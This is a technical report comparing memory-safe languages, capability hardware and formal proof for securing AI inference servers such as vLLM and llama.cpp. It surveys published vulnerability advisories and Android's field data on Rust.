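# Memory-safe languages, capability hardware and formal proof for securing AI serving software

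## AI serving software and what "memory-safe" and "verified" mean

AI serving software runs trained models for users. It receives a request over the network, converts it into numbers, runs the model on those numbers using one or more GPUs (the processors that do the arithmetic for most large models) and sends back an answer. The serving stack is all the software and firmware between the request and the answer. Its central program is the inference server, which loads the model, schedules requests and runs the model on the GPUs.

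While the model runs, its weights and customers' prompts, documents and replies sit in memory in readable form. The weights are learned numbers that may have cost many millions of dollars to train. A programming mistake in any layer of the software can expose the weights or the customers' data. Engineers can rule out whole classes of mistake by rewriting code in a safer language, adding checks in software or hardware, or proving mathematically that a program behaves as intended. These methods vary enormously in cost, and the words "memory-safe" and "verified" cover quite different guarantees.

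### One request, layer by layer

vLLM is a good example of AI serving software. *Keeping vLLM Production Quality* (Luu, 2026) describes it as the most widely used open-source inference server, with support for more than 1,000 model architectures. According to vLLM's *Architecture Overview*, a request first reaches a web front end, a Python process that handles the HTTP connection, loads any images or audio, and runs the tokenizer, which cuts text into fragments (tokens) and replaces each with an integer. Tokenizers are usually compiled Rust or C++ libraries that Python calls.

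The integers then go to a second Python process, the engine core. Its scheduler continuously chooses which requests join the next batch. It also manages the KV cache, the stored intermediate results for text already processed, which a server may reuse for later requests. The engine core sends each batch to worker processes, one per GPU, which hold the weights and run the model. A machine with four GPUs therefore runs six processes: one front end, one engine core and four workers.

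Inside a worker, Python code describes the model in PyTorch, a library whose compiled C++ core allocates GPU memory and launches GPU kernels, the functions that run in parallel on a GPU. Programmers write most GPU kernels in CUDA, NVIDIA's extension of C++, or in Triton, a Python-like language with its own compiler. According to *The Anatomy of a Triton Attention Kernel* (2025), vLLM leaves the simpler layers of a model as PyTorch code that a compiler optimises automatically. It keeps the attention layers, which relate each token to the earlier ones and matter most for speed, in a separate backend.

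Every launch passes through the GPU driver, which is written mostly in C and C++ and runs partly inside the operating system's kernel, with full privileges. The driver communicates with firmware on small control processors within the GPU, which is traditionally written in C as well. The host operating system beneath the driver is usually Linux, which is written in C with a little Rust. Cloud machines often also run a hypervisor, which divides one physical machine among several virtual ones and is also written mostly in C.

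The safer languages are at the top of the stack, and the lower layers have more privilege. Even the top layer is less safe than it looks, because the Python interpreter is written in C. The Cambridge technical report *It is time to standardize principles and practices for software memory safety* (Watson, Baldwin and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about language runtimes in general.

### Why the fast parts are C++ and CUDA

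A language model generates one or a few tokens at a time, and each step needs a pass through the whole model. The CPU does bookkeeping between passes, and vLLM's developers found that this work matters more as GPUs get faster. Red Hat's *vLLM V1* (2025) puts one GPU pass for a small model, Llama-8B on an NVIDIA H100, at about 5 milliseconds. *RTP-LLM* (2026), a paper on Alibaba's inference server, reports that an early Python service layer added 10 to 20 milliseconds per model call on some workloads. If a 5-millisecond pass had to wait that long each time, the GPU would be idle for two-thirds to four-fifths of the time, though this comparison is rough because the figures come from different systems.

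Alibaba's engineers put batching, scheduling and KV cache management in a C++ runtime, with the model logic in Python and PyTorch. vLLM's developers kept a Python scheduler and split the server into processes so that CPU work overlaps with GPU work. A scheduler therefore doesn't have to be written in C++. Programmers have much less choice of language for GPU kernels, because they need close control over where data sits on the chip, and the mature tools for that are CUDA tools. Watson and colleagues also note that developers of performance-critical systems software had no memory-safe language available until Rust became viable over the past decade.

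AI serving software has begun to use Rust in its outer layers. vLLM's *Rust Frontend (experimental)* describes an optional replacement for the Python serving layer that leaves the engine in Python. NVIDIA's Dynamo, a framework for serving models across many machines, has a Rust tokenizer alongside CUDA code for the KV cache. For production, NVIDIA still recommends Dynamo's Python connection to vLLM and labels the Rust one a development preview. The Rust in these projects mostly replaces Python, which already prevents most memory errors in code written in it. The change may well make serving faster, but it leaves the underlying C++ and CUDA code unchanged.

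### Two kinds of memory error

A program is memory-safe if it accesses only the memory it is allowed to access. The spatial half of this property requires each access to stay within bounds, such as those of an array. The following C++ function violates this requirement.

```cpp
void store(const int* tokens, size_t n) {
    int buffer[512];
    for (size_t i = 0; i < n; ++i)
        buffer[i] = tokens[i];      // nothing checks that n <= 512
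}
```

A request with 600 tokens writes 88 integers past the end of the buffer, over whatever happens to lie there.

Temporal memory safety means that a program may use memory only while it is still allocated. In this example, every access is within bounds, but the last line uses memory that is no longer allocated.

```cpp
int* a = new int[512];    // holds customer A's tokens
delete[] a;               // A's request ends, the memory is free again
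int* b = new int[512];    // customer B may get the same memory
b[0] = 42;                // B's data
send_to_A(a[0]);          // stale pointer: A may receive B's data
```

Both examples are undefined behaviour, which means the language standard gives these actions no meaning and the compiled program may do anything. Signed integer overflow is also undefined in C++, so an optimising compiler may delete a safety check that could only fail after such an overflow.

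The second example leaks data directly, but the first can lead to something worse. Near a local buffer, a program typically stores the address where the processor will continue when the function ends. If integers from a request overwrite that address, the sender can influence what the processor does next. A stale pointer can have the same effect when the program treats the new data at that location as the address of a function. Watson and colleagues describe how attackers chain such errors until they can run arbitrary code, and stress that one wrong line among millions can be enough to give an attacker total control of a system.

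Arbitrary code running in a GPU worker can read the weights and every prompt in the current batch. To take over the whole machine, an attacker usually needs another flaw, in the driver or the operating system, both of which are written largely in C.

Compilers and processors already include defences, such as guard values beside the return address and random placement of code in memory. Watson and colleagues class these as weak protection. Some block only certain attack techniques, and others depend on secrets that an attacker can guess or leak.

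### A ladder of guarantees

The weakest level of assurance is that software has no known bugs. Reviewers have read the code, fuzzers (tools that feed a program many unusual inputs) have run against it, and developers have fixed the bugs found. These checks cover only what somebody tried. Watson and colleagues write that the rate of memory-safety vulnerabilities has stayed roughly constant despite decades of auditing and fuzzing. A clean result also goes out of date quickly for AI serving software. Luu counts 1,918 commits (sets of code changes) merged into vLLM in June 2026, about 64 a day.

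Memory safety, the next level of assurance, covers every input, including those nobody thought of, but many security problems can occur without a memory error. The release notes for vLLM *v0.29.0* include fixes for two such problems. One keeps users' API keys out of the startup log, and the other stops an overlong field in a request from exhausting the scheduler's CPU time.

Memory safety leaves a subtler gap in inference servers. vLLM reserves large regions of GPU memory for the KV cache and hands them out in numbered blocks. If the scheduler gives block 17 to a new customer while an old request is still using it, one customer's text can affect another's answer. This is in effect the stale-pointer bug described above, but every access stays inside memory the program is allowed to use, so no bounds check fails, and rewriting the scheduler in Rust would not by itself help.

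A stronger guarantee than memory safety is a proof that a program has no run-time errors, meaning that no input can trigger an arithmetic overflow, a division by zero, an out-of-range index or a similar fault. When a memory-safe Rust server tries to use an out-of-range index, the program stops, which protects the data but cuts off every customer on that server. A program with this proof never tries to use such an index. The same vLLM release fixed 32-bit integer overflows in several GPU kernels, one of which appeared only with very long inputs, the sort of case that tests miss and a proof must cover. A program without run-time errors can still give wrong answers, as a scheduler would if it gave block 17 to everybody.

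Functional correctness means that a program has been proved to do what its specification says on every allowed input. Watson and colleagues point out that this implies memory safety and the absence of undefined behaviour. The proof does not cover anything the specification omits, which commonly includes running time and the contents of log files.

The top rung, proved isolation between programs, is a property of the operating system or hypervisor. The proof shows that one program, even a hostile one, cannot read or alter another's memory except through channels that the system's policy allows. This rung doesn't fit the ladder exactly, because it combines functional correctness with a security theorem about one special program. The proof generally doesn't cover side channels, which are leaks through timing or shared hardware state, or anything that happens within one process. The second gap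 is a problem for AI serving because inference servers save money by running many users' requests on one copy of the model. If those users are different tenants (customers who share the same machines), even perfect isolation of the process doesn't separate them from each other.

### What a proof rests on

A specification is the precise statement of what a program must do, against which a proof is checked. It is hard to write one that is neither too weak nor too strict. For the KV cache, a specification might require that the server never give one block to two active requests. A server that refuses all requests would satisfy this, so the specification must also require that requests get blocks while free ones remain. The first requirement is also too strict, because real servers deliberately let requests that begin with the same text share blocks to save computation. The specification therefore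 needs a rule for which requests may share blocks, which is a policy decision about customers' privacy that can't be settled by proof.

GPU kernels raise a different problem. The textbook formula for attention uses exact real numbers, but a GPU rounds at every step and often uses very low-precision numbers to save time. A definition of "correct" for a kernel therefore has to state how much error is acceptable.

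The trusted base is everything that must be correct for a guarantee to hold, such as the compiler, the hardware model and the proof checker. For a Rust program, it includes the compiler and all unsafe Rust, the marked sections where the programmer rather than the compiler is responsible for memory safety. Watson and colleagues regard some unsafe Rust as unavoidable in practice, since the standard library itself contains it, and they note that checking it currently relies on human review. In a serving stack, the trusted base also includes the driver, GPU firmware and operating system that the scheduler runs on. A vulnerability in any of these can expose the scheduler's memory, even if the scheduler itself has been proved correct.

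### The rival approaches and their price

Watson and colleagues sort strong memory-safety technology into four groups: memory-safe languages, formal methods (mathematical proofs about programs), hardware memory protection, and compartmentalization, which confines a program so that a successful attacker gains little. Six practical options for the serving stack use the first three groups.

- Rewriting in Rust moves code to a language whose ownership rules let the compiler reject most memory errors before the program runs.
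- Hardening existing C++ keeps the code and adds checks, for instance on array accesses through the standard library.
- CHERI is a processor design in which every pointer becomes a capability, carrying hardware-enforced bounds and permissions that software cannot forge.
- Rust verifiers such as Verus and Kani check properties that the programmer states about Rust code, in some cases including unsafe parts.
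- SPARK is a subset of the Ada language with tools that can prove the absence of run-time errors, and more if the programmer writes fuller specifications.
- Full machine-checked proof, as for the operating-system kernel seL4, shows that the implementation does only what its specification allows, with software checking every step.

Hardened C++ fits poorly into the Cambridge grouping. Watson and colleagues credit its standard-library checks with strong spatial safety for the library's own data structures, but these checks do little to prevent the use of stale pointers.

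The approaches also differ in what they require. According to the Cambridge account, formal methods give very high assurance at a very substantial development cost, while Rust gives somewhat less assurance for much less money. CHERI needs few changes to existing code, but it uses chip area and memory, and somebody must first build and sell the chips. Watson and colleagues cite an industry estimate that rewriting code at scale costs about $1 trillion per billion lines, or $1,000 a line. That figure dates from 2024 and is probably too high now that AI agents write code. Agents also add to the code that needs checking. For example, vLLM (2026) published an account in October of agent-assisted tuning of GPU code for a single model.

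This report compares measures by assurance per dollar, which is the expected harm from the flaws a measure removes, divided by the cost of applying and maintaining it. Expected harm depends on the likelihood of an attack as well as the damage, so removing a hundred flaws that no attacker can reach adds almost no assurance per dollar. Maintenance matters just as much for a program that changes 64 times a day, because a proof about last month's scheduler may not hold for today's.

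Nobody has measured this ratio directly for a serving stack. The available evidence covers parts of it, in units that cannot be converted into each other. Records of reported flaws show what researchers found, which depends heavily on where they looked. Field data from companies that adopted a safer language cover real products over years, but much else changed in that time. Controlled measurements give clear figures for slowdown or bugs caught, but on programs that the experimenters picked. An attack experiment shows that something is possible on particular hardware, but not how often it happens. Cost records from proof projects bear on the other half of the ratio, but they are few and mostly cover small systems built by specialists. Company case reports tend to come from firms that were pleased with the outcome. For quantities that nobody has observed, such as the chance that an attacker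 finds a given flaw before its owner does, there are only surveys of expert opinion.

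## Recorded flaws in inference servers

When someone finds a security flaw in an inference server, the project or a security company usually publishes an advisory that names the affected versions and describes the weakness and the fix. Most flaws also get a CVE number, which identifies them in a shared international catalogue, and a severity score from 0 to 10. Advisories are the most direct evidence of what goes wrong in this software. Only about one in eleven vLLM advisories concerns memory corruption or exposure.

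### Seven classes of flaw in vLLM

On 23 October 2026, GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Vllm package* listed 55 notices from 2025 and 2026 about vLLM's Python package. The table puts each notice in a single class, based on the mistake behind the flaw.

| Class of flaw | 2025 | 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resource exhaustion | 5 | 13 | 18 |
| Other logic errors and disclosures | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| Crash from an unhandled error | 2 | 7 | 9 |
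| Unsafe deserialization or code loading | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| Memory corruption or exposure | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Request forgery | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Missing or broken authentication | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| All | 18 | 37 | 55 |

In the largest class of flaws, a request exhausts the server's memory, processor time or disk space. Unsafe deserialization turns received bytes into program objects in a way that lets the sender run code. In request forgery, the sender makes the server fetch an address the sender can't reach directly, such as one on the company's private network.

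Some notices fit two classes, and GitLab lists one video flaw twice. The list is also incomplete. For example, it omits *PYSEC-2026-2010* (2026), a flaw in the open-source vulnerability database OSV that let a malicious model repository run code when vLLM loaded the model. Including it would raise the zero in the 2026 column to at least one. Errors of this size don't change the main pattern that exhaustion and crashes make up about half of the list.

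Of the five memory flaws, two are in GPU kernels, two involve how PyTorch loads certain tensors (arrays of numbers), and one is in a third-party image decoder. All five are in compiled code underneath the Python, so rewriting vLLM's scheduler in Rust would not have removed any of them.

Counting flaws treats them all as equally serious, which is misleading. A crash interrupts service for a few minutes, while a flaw that lets an attacker run code can let them steal the model weights. Most of the memory and deserialization flaws allow code execution, so these 12 notices may well represent more expected harm than the other 43.

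A similar count for llama.cpp would probably look very different, because it is written in C and C++. CVELogic, a site that aggregates flaw records, lists buffer overflow and memory corruption as common weaknesses in software from the same developers. But the number of llama.cpp advisories depends heavily on what the project accepts as a vulnerability. An earlier version of its *SECURITY.md* excluded every topic in the file's chapter on secure use from its definition of a vulnerability. *security* (ngxson, 2026), a change that the project merged in January, narrowed the definition further.

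Recent records for two other servers also concern availability. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-112082* (2026) describes a denial-of-service flaw in SGLang's scheduler, and OffSeq's notice on CVE-2026-137657 (2026) describes a way to exhaust LMDeploy's memory without logging in. Two records are too few to estimate what proportion of inference-server flaws affect availability.

The larger samples mix inference servers with other AI software. In *Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra*, Dong, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 251 flaws made public from January 2024 onwards in 18 projects, including training and agent frameworks. The most common pattern across projects was resource exhaustion in serving interfaces (16 flaws in four projects), followed by access-control bypasses (13 in four), request forgery (11 in seven) and unsafe deserialization of models (9 in five). *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems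 in the Wild* (2026) covers 295 GitHub advisories that mention language models. Code injection is the most common label, and the study found no type of programming weakness specific to language models.

### A memory error in llama.cpp

llama.cpp has an optional RPC (remote procedure call) server, which lets one machine run part of a model on another. ThreatRoundup's *CVE-2026-137567* (2026) describes an out-of-bounds write in this server, with a severity score of 9.3. The server accepts memory addresses from its clients. When the destination was an empty tensor, it also accepted an address outside the buffer. A client without credentials could therefore overwrite other memory, and so crash the server or run code on it.

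Safe Rust doesn't let a program turn a number from the network into a pointer and write through it. The programmer would have to give the position as an offset into a buffer, and Rust would check that offset. A careless programmer could still reproduce the flaw in Rust by keeping raw addresses in the protocol and using unsafe Rust to write to them. This would be tempting if the buffer were in GPU memory, which Rust's checks don't cover.

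The RPC code has had similar flaws before. Intruder's *CVE-2024-42479* covers a 2024 flaw that allowed writes to arbitrary addresses. In a 2026 flaw on CVELogic's list, which the developers fixed in build b8492, the server skipped all bounds checks when one field was zero. The November flaw first appears almost 3,000 builds later, in b11450, so it came in with newer code.

The code that reads model files has a similar history. OSV's *CVE-2025-53630* (2025) describes an integer overflow that led to reads and writes outside a buffer. According to Intruder, the fix did not cover some areas, and a later overflow in the same source file let a malicious model write at least 528 bytes past the end of a buffer.

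Model files are hard to check because every field can be valid on its own while the combination is not. For example, a tensor's stated shape may not match the amount of data supplied for it. Keys's conference talk *AI Security at Scale* traces such mismatches through vLLM, SGLang, llama.cpp and other tools. In one public case, values from a model file made GPU code read outside its memory. Writing the file reader in Rust would protect the reader from such a file, but the reader would still pass the bad values to the GPU code unless the programmer had added a check to compare them.

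### Running an attacker's code without a memory error

LMCache stores KV cache data outside the inference server so that several vLLM workers can share it. On 7 October 2026 the security company JFrog disclosed a flaw that let anyone who could connect to LMCache's standalone server run code on it without logging in.

The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026) attributes the flaw to the server's decoding of one type of message with pickle, Python's own format for storing objects. Pickle data can include instructions to call functions, and Python follows them while decoding. Every memory access stays within bounds, and Python works as designed.

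By default, the server accepts connections only from its own machine. Operators who share a cache between machines have to change this. LMCache's example setup for Kubernetes, which manages clusters of machines, accepted connections on every network interface. JFrog's score of 9.8 applies to a server that other machines can reach, so it overstates the danger of a default installation.

A fix was available by 16 October. According to OffSeq's *LMCache* (2026), the developers replaced pickle with a format that allows only listed data types. They also closed the example deployments to outside connections and stopped running the official containers as root, the administrator account. OffSeq does not mention a new login requirement. Its record labels the flaw "missing authentication", so a count by label would not include it among deserialization flaws.

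LightLLM, another Python inference server, had almost the same flaw three weeks earlier. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-90919* (2026) reports that LightLLM's configuration server used pickle to decode the first message from any client. Four of vLLM's seven deserialization flaws from 2025 were also in connections between parts of the server, which the developers apparently assumed outsiders could not reach.

A Rust rewrite would probably have prevented these flaws, because Rust's usual decoding libraries build only the types of data that the programmer has declared. This protection is separate from memory safety. LMCache's developers got much the same benefit in nine days by changing the message format while keeping the code in Python.

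### Exhaustion, crashes and forged requests

A small compressed image can take up enormous memory when decoded, so Pillow, the Python imaging library, limits how many pixels it will decode. In vLLM, the code for the Nemotron-VL model family changed this limit for the whole process. Ferris (2026) reports in *vLLM Patches Unauth Memory DoS in 0.25.0* that a client without credentials could then exhaust the server's memory. The flaw, CVE-2026-116177, has a severity score of 7.5. Ferris argues that this score understates the harm, because GPU servers are expensive to restart and often can't resume interrupted jobs cleanly.

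Users could have installed the fix at least a month before Ferris's late-October article, which says vLLM had patched the flaw that week. The fix is in version 0.25.0, and The Hacker News dates the later version 0.30.0 to 22 September. An attacker could have discovered the flaw just as early by comparing the patched version with the one before it.

Limits also fail when a program applies them too late. vLLM has a documented limit of 25 MB for audio uploads, but some versions read the whole file into memory before checking its size, according to *CVE-2026-55646* (2026), a record from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute.

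In each of the nine crash flaws, a single request, which need not be large, triggers an unhandled error that stops the engine core or a worker. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-54234* describes an invalid token that crashes a worker and interrupts service for every client until the worker restarts. A Rust version of the server could easily stop in the same way.

vLLM's request forgery flaws come from its ability to fetch images from addresses in a request. The developers added a check on the host name. According to the security tracker of NixOS, a Linux distribution, the check used one library to interpret the address and the code that fetched the image used another. The two libraries could disagree about which host an address named, so a forbidden address could pass the check. GitLab also lists a later flaw in which the code for another model family, MiMo, fetched images without using the check at all.

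At least seven of the 55 vLLM notices describe a code path that an earlier fix or an existing limit had missed. Patching each path separately takes little work at first, but developers can still add new paths without the same protection.

### Combinations of flaws

vLLM's video flaw, CVE-2026-22778, combined two mistakes and has a score of 9.8. Python code included memory addresses in its error messages, and a JPEG 2000 decoder could write past the end of a buffer. The addresses let an attacker get around the random placement of code in memory, so a malicious video could run commands on a default installation that served a video model. A memory-safe decoder would have broken this chain. Removing the addresses would also have made it much harder to use, but vLLM's first attempt missed some of the error messages.

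Wiz, a cloud-security company, disclosed a similar chain of flaws in NVIDIA's Triton Inference Server in August 2025. An error message revealed the name of a private region of shared memory. A public interface accepted that name from clients, which let an attacker read and corrupt the region and then run code on the server. Rust would not have stopped the interface from accepting the name. The server needed to check that clients used only regions they had registered themselves.

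### Which remedies work for which flaws

The table shows how the main remedies apply to each class of flaw. "If specified" means a proof helps only when the specification includes the relevant requirement.

| Class of flaw | Rust | Hardened C++ | CHERI | Proof of no run-time errors | Proof of functional correctness | Configuration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory corruption | Mostly | Partly | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Partly |
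| Unsafe deserialization | Mostly | No | No | No | If specified | Partly |
| Missing authentication | No | No | No | No | If specified | Mostly |
| Request forgery | Partly | No | No | No | If specified | Mostly |
| Resource exhaustion | No | No | No | No | If specified | Partly |
| Crash from an unhandled error | Partly | No | No | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Other logic errors | No | No | No | No | If specified | Rarely |

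Rust gets "mostly" for memory corruption because unsafe Rust and GPU code remain, and "mostly" for deserialization because of its libraries. Against request forgery, a Rust programmer can define a type for approved addresses and make the fetching function accept only that type. The compiler then rejects any new code that skips the address check. This would have caught the MiMo flaw but not the disagreement between the two libraries. For crashes, Rust makes programmers handle many errors explicitly, though they can still choose to stop the program. Rust has no built-in limit on how much memory or time a request uses, and it can't determine who should have access.

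Hardened C++ would probably have missed the llama.cpp RPC flaw because the program used a raw address instead of a standard-library container. CHERI would have caught it because a number from the network isn't a capability. The server would have to derive a pointer from its own capability for the buffer, and the processor would block a write outside that buffer. CHERI is rated "mostly" because it needs additional software support to catch stale pointers. Both methods usually stop the program when they detect an error, so they don't prevent crashes. Neither can prevent attacks through pickle, because the Python interpreter makes only permitted memory accesses when it follows a sender's instructions.

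A proof that code has no run-time errors rules out both memory corruption and unexpected crashes in that code. It would not cover the JPEG 2000 decoder unless someone had also proved the decoder free of such errors. These proofs normally put no limit on running time and assume that enough memory is available, so resource exhaustion remains possible.

For functional correctness, compare two possible specifications for reading from a cache server.

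```text
A.  read(caller, key) = store[key]

B.  read(caller, key) = store[key]   if allowed(caller, key)
                      = "refused"    otherwise
```

A server without a login can satisfy A. The proof would guarantee that it returns the right data to everyone who asks, including an attacker. B requires authentication, but it applies only after the server has decoded the message, and LMCache's flaw took effect during decoding. To rule it out, the specification would also have to say that decoding returns a value and does nothing else. Pickle can't meet that requirement, so the attempted proof would have failed and exposed the problem.

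From version 0.3.0 until 0.22.0, a client could bypass vLLM's API key check. The NixOS record attributes the flaw to the web servers underneath vLLM and to the trust that its web framework, Starlette, placed in them. A proof about vLLM's own check would probably have treated the web servers and Starlette as part of the trusted base, and so would have missed the flaw.

Changing the configuration is the easiest remedy and often the quickest. An operator can put a login gateway in front of the server and keep internal ports private. A firewall rule that stops the server from contacting internal addresses blocks most request forgery, whatever the mistake in the code. But a private port doesn't protect the server from another machine in the cluster that an attacker already controls, and a customer's malicious image still arrives through the public interface. Automatic restarts help with crashes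 only until the attacker sends the request again. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-5497*, which covers one of vLLM's memory exhaustion flaws, offers no workaround that meets the company's standards.

### AI bug-finding and the value of a remaining flaw

The best recent evidence on how AI affects the discovery and exploitation of software flaws comes from large technology companies. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected US firms, including NVIDIA, early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find and exploit flaws with little human help. In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, Mosk (2026) compared these firms with Chinese and Russian technology firms, which had no access. The firms with access more than doubled their disclosures of flaws and fixed reported flaws as quickly as before.

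Before the launch, attackers exploited only 1.4% of these firms' flaws within a month of disclosure. That share then fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to Chinese firms, mainly because attackers were already using a smaller share of the flaws when they were disclosed. The number of exploited flaws did not change, so the lower share doesn't mean that there were fewer successful attacks. The drop fits Mosk's interpretation that the firms were finding flaws that attackers had not yet found.

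When attackers find a flaw first, a fix can take a long time. Mosk cites research in which such flaws stayed unpatched for a median of 9 days and a mean of 34 days after someone detected the attack. Open-source projects may be slower. llama.cpp's volunteer maintainers ask in *SECURITY.md* for at least 90 days to fix a flaw before it becomes public. ThreatRoundup lists no known exploitation of November's RPC flaw, but its record dates from the day of publication, so it is weak evidence that no one has exploited the flaw.

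AI also changes where researchers look for flaws. Mosk found that outside researchers who had worked only on the Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there after the project began, while their reports on other vendors' code rose to about 2.5 times the earlier number. vLLM advisories doubled between 2025 and October 2026. Some of that increase may come from researchers moving to new targets or using better tools, and some from new features. Advisory counts can't separate these causes, so a rising count doesn't necessarily mean the software is getting worse.

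Once a flaw is public, AI can also search for the same mistake in other projects. Dong and colleagues built InfraScope, a group of AI agents, to help defenders do this. In a test with 8 known flaws and 20 projects, it reported 31 possible flaws, of which 24 were real. Attackers could use the same method. For example, either side could have started from LightLLM's pickle flaw and gone on to check LMCache.

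Whether AI makes a remaining flaw more dangerous depends on who benefits more. Suppose attackers find a particular flaw at an average rate of *a* per year and defenders at a rate of *d*, and the code stays in use for *T* years. If both rates are constant and defenders fix what they find immediately, the chance that attackers find it first is

P = a / (a + d) × (1 − e^(−(a + d)T)).

With an illustrative rate of 0.05 per year for each side, the chance that attackers find a flaw before defenders within two years is about 9%, because usually nobody finds it. If AI makes both sides ten times faster, the chance rises to about 43%. If only defenders become ten times faster, it falls from 9% to about 6%.

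Anyone can read the source code of vLLM or llama.cpp, so the balance between attackers and defenders depends mainly on which models each can use and how quickly operators install fixes. If attackers have comparable tools, flaws that were once safe to ignore become worth removing, and measures that remove a whole class of flaws become more valuable. The same tools also make it easier to keep the existing C++ and repair flaws one at a time, but this works only if the repairs cover every path to the flaw, and vLLM's often did not.

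## Field data from Rust adoption

The most informative field data on Rust come from Android, Google's phone operating system. Its developers began moving new code to memory-safe languages around 2019, and Google has published figures on the flaws that remain. In 2026, several companies used AI agents to port large programs to Rust, which has changed the cost of a rewrite.

### How Rust prevents memory errors

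Every value in a Rust program has exactly one owner, usually a variable. When the owner goes out of scope, the program frees the value automatically. Assigning the value to another variable or passing it to a function transfers ownership, and the compiler rejects any later use of the old variable. Safe Rust therefore can't free the same memory twice.

Code can also borrow a value through a reference. A value may have any number of read-only references at once, or one reference that allows changes, but never both. This prevents a common C++ error, in which adding an item to a list moves the list to a bigger block of memory while another part of the program still holds a pointer to the old block. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) lists a bug of this kind in Bun, a program that runs JavaScript. A callback caused a hash table to reorganise, which left stale pointers.

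The compiler also works out each reference's lifetime, the part of the program in which the reference must stay valid, and checks that the value it points to exists throughout that part. The earlier stale-pointer example looks like this in Rust.

```rust
let a = vec![7; 512];     // a owns customer A's tokens
let first = &a[0];        // first borrows from a
drop(a);                  // A's request ends: free the memory
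send_to_a(*first);        // but first is still in use here
```

The compiler rejects the third line with the message "cannot move out of `a` because it is borrowed". Without the last line the program would compile, because nothing would use the reference after the call to `drop`.

These checks happen before the program runs, so they don't slow it down. But an array index may depend on a request, so Rust checks each index at run time unless the compiler can tell that it is always in range. If the check fails, the program stops. A program writing a 600-token request into a 512-entry buffer would stop at the 513th write instead of overwriting the memory after the buffer.

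### Unsafe Rust and calls into other languages

Some programs need to do things that the compiler can't check, such as reading from an address that a hardware device supplies. Rust allows this only in code marked `unsafe`. There, the programmer may follow raw pointers, which have no owner or lifetime, and call functions whose safety the compiler can't check. Even there, the compiler still applies its usual rules to ordinary references.

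Good practice is to wrap unsafe Rust in a safe function that checks every condition the unsafe code depends on. If the wrapper misses one, a caller who writes only safe Rust can trigger undefined behaviour. In *FORGE Lab uses agentic tools to identify memory safety issues in Rust*, Bae (2026) reports that Microsoft researchers found such mistakes even in Rust's core and standard libraries, which nearly all Rust programs depend on.

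Calls from Rust into C++ or CUDA code normally need unsafe Rust too. The compiler checks only the types in the function's declaration, which don't show how long the called code will keep a pointer. Sumner gives an example from the port of Bun. The Rust code called libuv, a C library for input and output, to close a pipe, and then freed the pipe's memory. But libuv finishes closing a pipe slightly later and still held the pointer, so the program would have used freed memory and then freed it a second time. The code compiled, but an AI reviewer caught the mistake before Bun's developers merged it.

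Inference servers run the same risk whenever they launch a GPU kernel, because the CPU keeps running while the GPU works. If a Rust scheduler reused a buffer before a kernel had finished with it, that kernel could overwrite another customer's data. The Rust compiler also can't check what a GPU kernel written in CUDA does with memory.

### One near-miss in 5 million lines

By November 2025 Android contained about 5 million lines of Rust. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports one potential memory-safety flaw in all of that code. The flaw, CVE-2025-48530, was a buffer overflow in unsafe Rust in CrabbyAVIF, a library that reads AVIF images. Google fixed it before any public release. Android's default memory allocator would also have stopped it from corrupting memory. The allocator surrounds large allocations with pages that the program can't access, so an overflow there causes a crash.

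One flaw in 5 million lines of Rust is a density of 0.2 per million. Vander Stoep puts the historical density for C and C++ in Android at about 1,000 per million lines and claims a reduction of more than a thousandfold. The ratio of the two densities is about 5,000.

A ratio based on a count of one is unreliable. If flaws are found independently of one another, the count follows a Poisson distribution, and the endpoints of the 95% interval for its expected value λ are the solutions of two equations.

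```text
lower limit:   1 − e^(−λ)       = 0.025    →   λ ≈ 0.025
upper limit:   (1 + λ) e^(−λ)   = 0.025    →   λ ≈ 5.57
```

Dividing by 5 gives between 0.005 and 1.1 flaws per million lines of Rust, so the density in C and C++ is between about 900 and 200,000 times higher. Google's figure of "more than 1,000" times is near the low end of this range.

Unsafe Rust also appears to be less error-prone than C, based on the same count. It makes up about 4% of Android's Rust, or 200,000 lines, which would contain about 200 memory-safety flaws if they were as error-prone as C. Even the count's upper limit of 5.57 is 36 times lower. Vander Stoep isn't sure why, but suggests that unsafe blocks get more scrutiny, that wrapping them in safe functions makes them easier to reason about, and that most of Rust's checks still apply inside them.

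The interval accounts only for chance, not for other problems with the comparison. Vander Stoep doesn't explain how Google arrived at the figure for C and C++. Android's Rust is also young, so people have had less time to find its flaws. Google's earlier work assumed that a flaw survives for 2.5 years on average. If the average line of Rust were one year old, people would have found about a third of its flaws by now. That would cut the ratio from 5,000 to about 1,600, and the bottom of the interval to about 300.

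Google also didn't assign components to languages at random. Android's first production Rust driver arrived only with its 6.12 Linux kernel, so the C and C++ figure probably includes much more driver code, which is hard to write safely in any language. Researchers also tend to look for memory errors in C and C++, where they expect them, and Bae's results suggest that a determined search of Rust code finds more.

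These problems still seem unlikely to explain most of the gap. If Rust were as prone to memory-safety flaws as C++, Android's Rust would contain about 5,000 of them, and everybody would have missed all but one. A hundredfold reduction looks like a safe assumption, and the exact multiple hardly matters for comparing costs. A hundredfold reduction removes 99% of memory-safety flaws, and a 5,000-fold reduction removes 99.98%. Either way, nearly all the remaining risk comes from other kinds of flaw and from code in other languages.

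### Rollbacks, reviews and the 70% figure

Android's developers roll back (withdraw after merging) medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ changes of similar size. Rust changes also need about 20% fewer revisions and spend about 25% less time in review. If these differences came entirely from the language, Rust would improve assurance per dollar both by removing flaws and by lowering maintenance costs.

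Vander Stoep limited the comparison to Android's own platform developers, many of whom write both Rust and C++. This controls for some differences between developers, but not for differences between tasks. A C++ change is more likely to touch old code that many other components rely on, which makes it harder to review and easier to get wrong. The published charts also omit the absolute rollback rates, so a fall from 4% to 1% would look the same as a fall from 0.4% to 0.1%, though it would save far more money.

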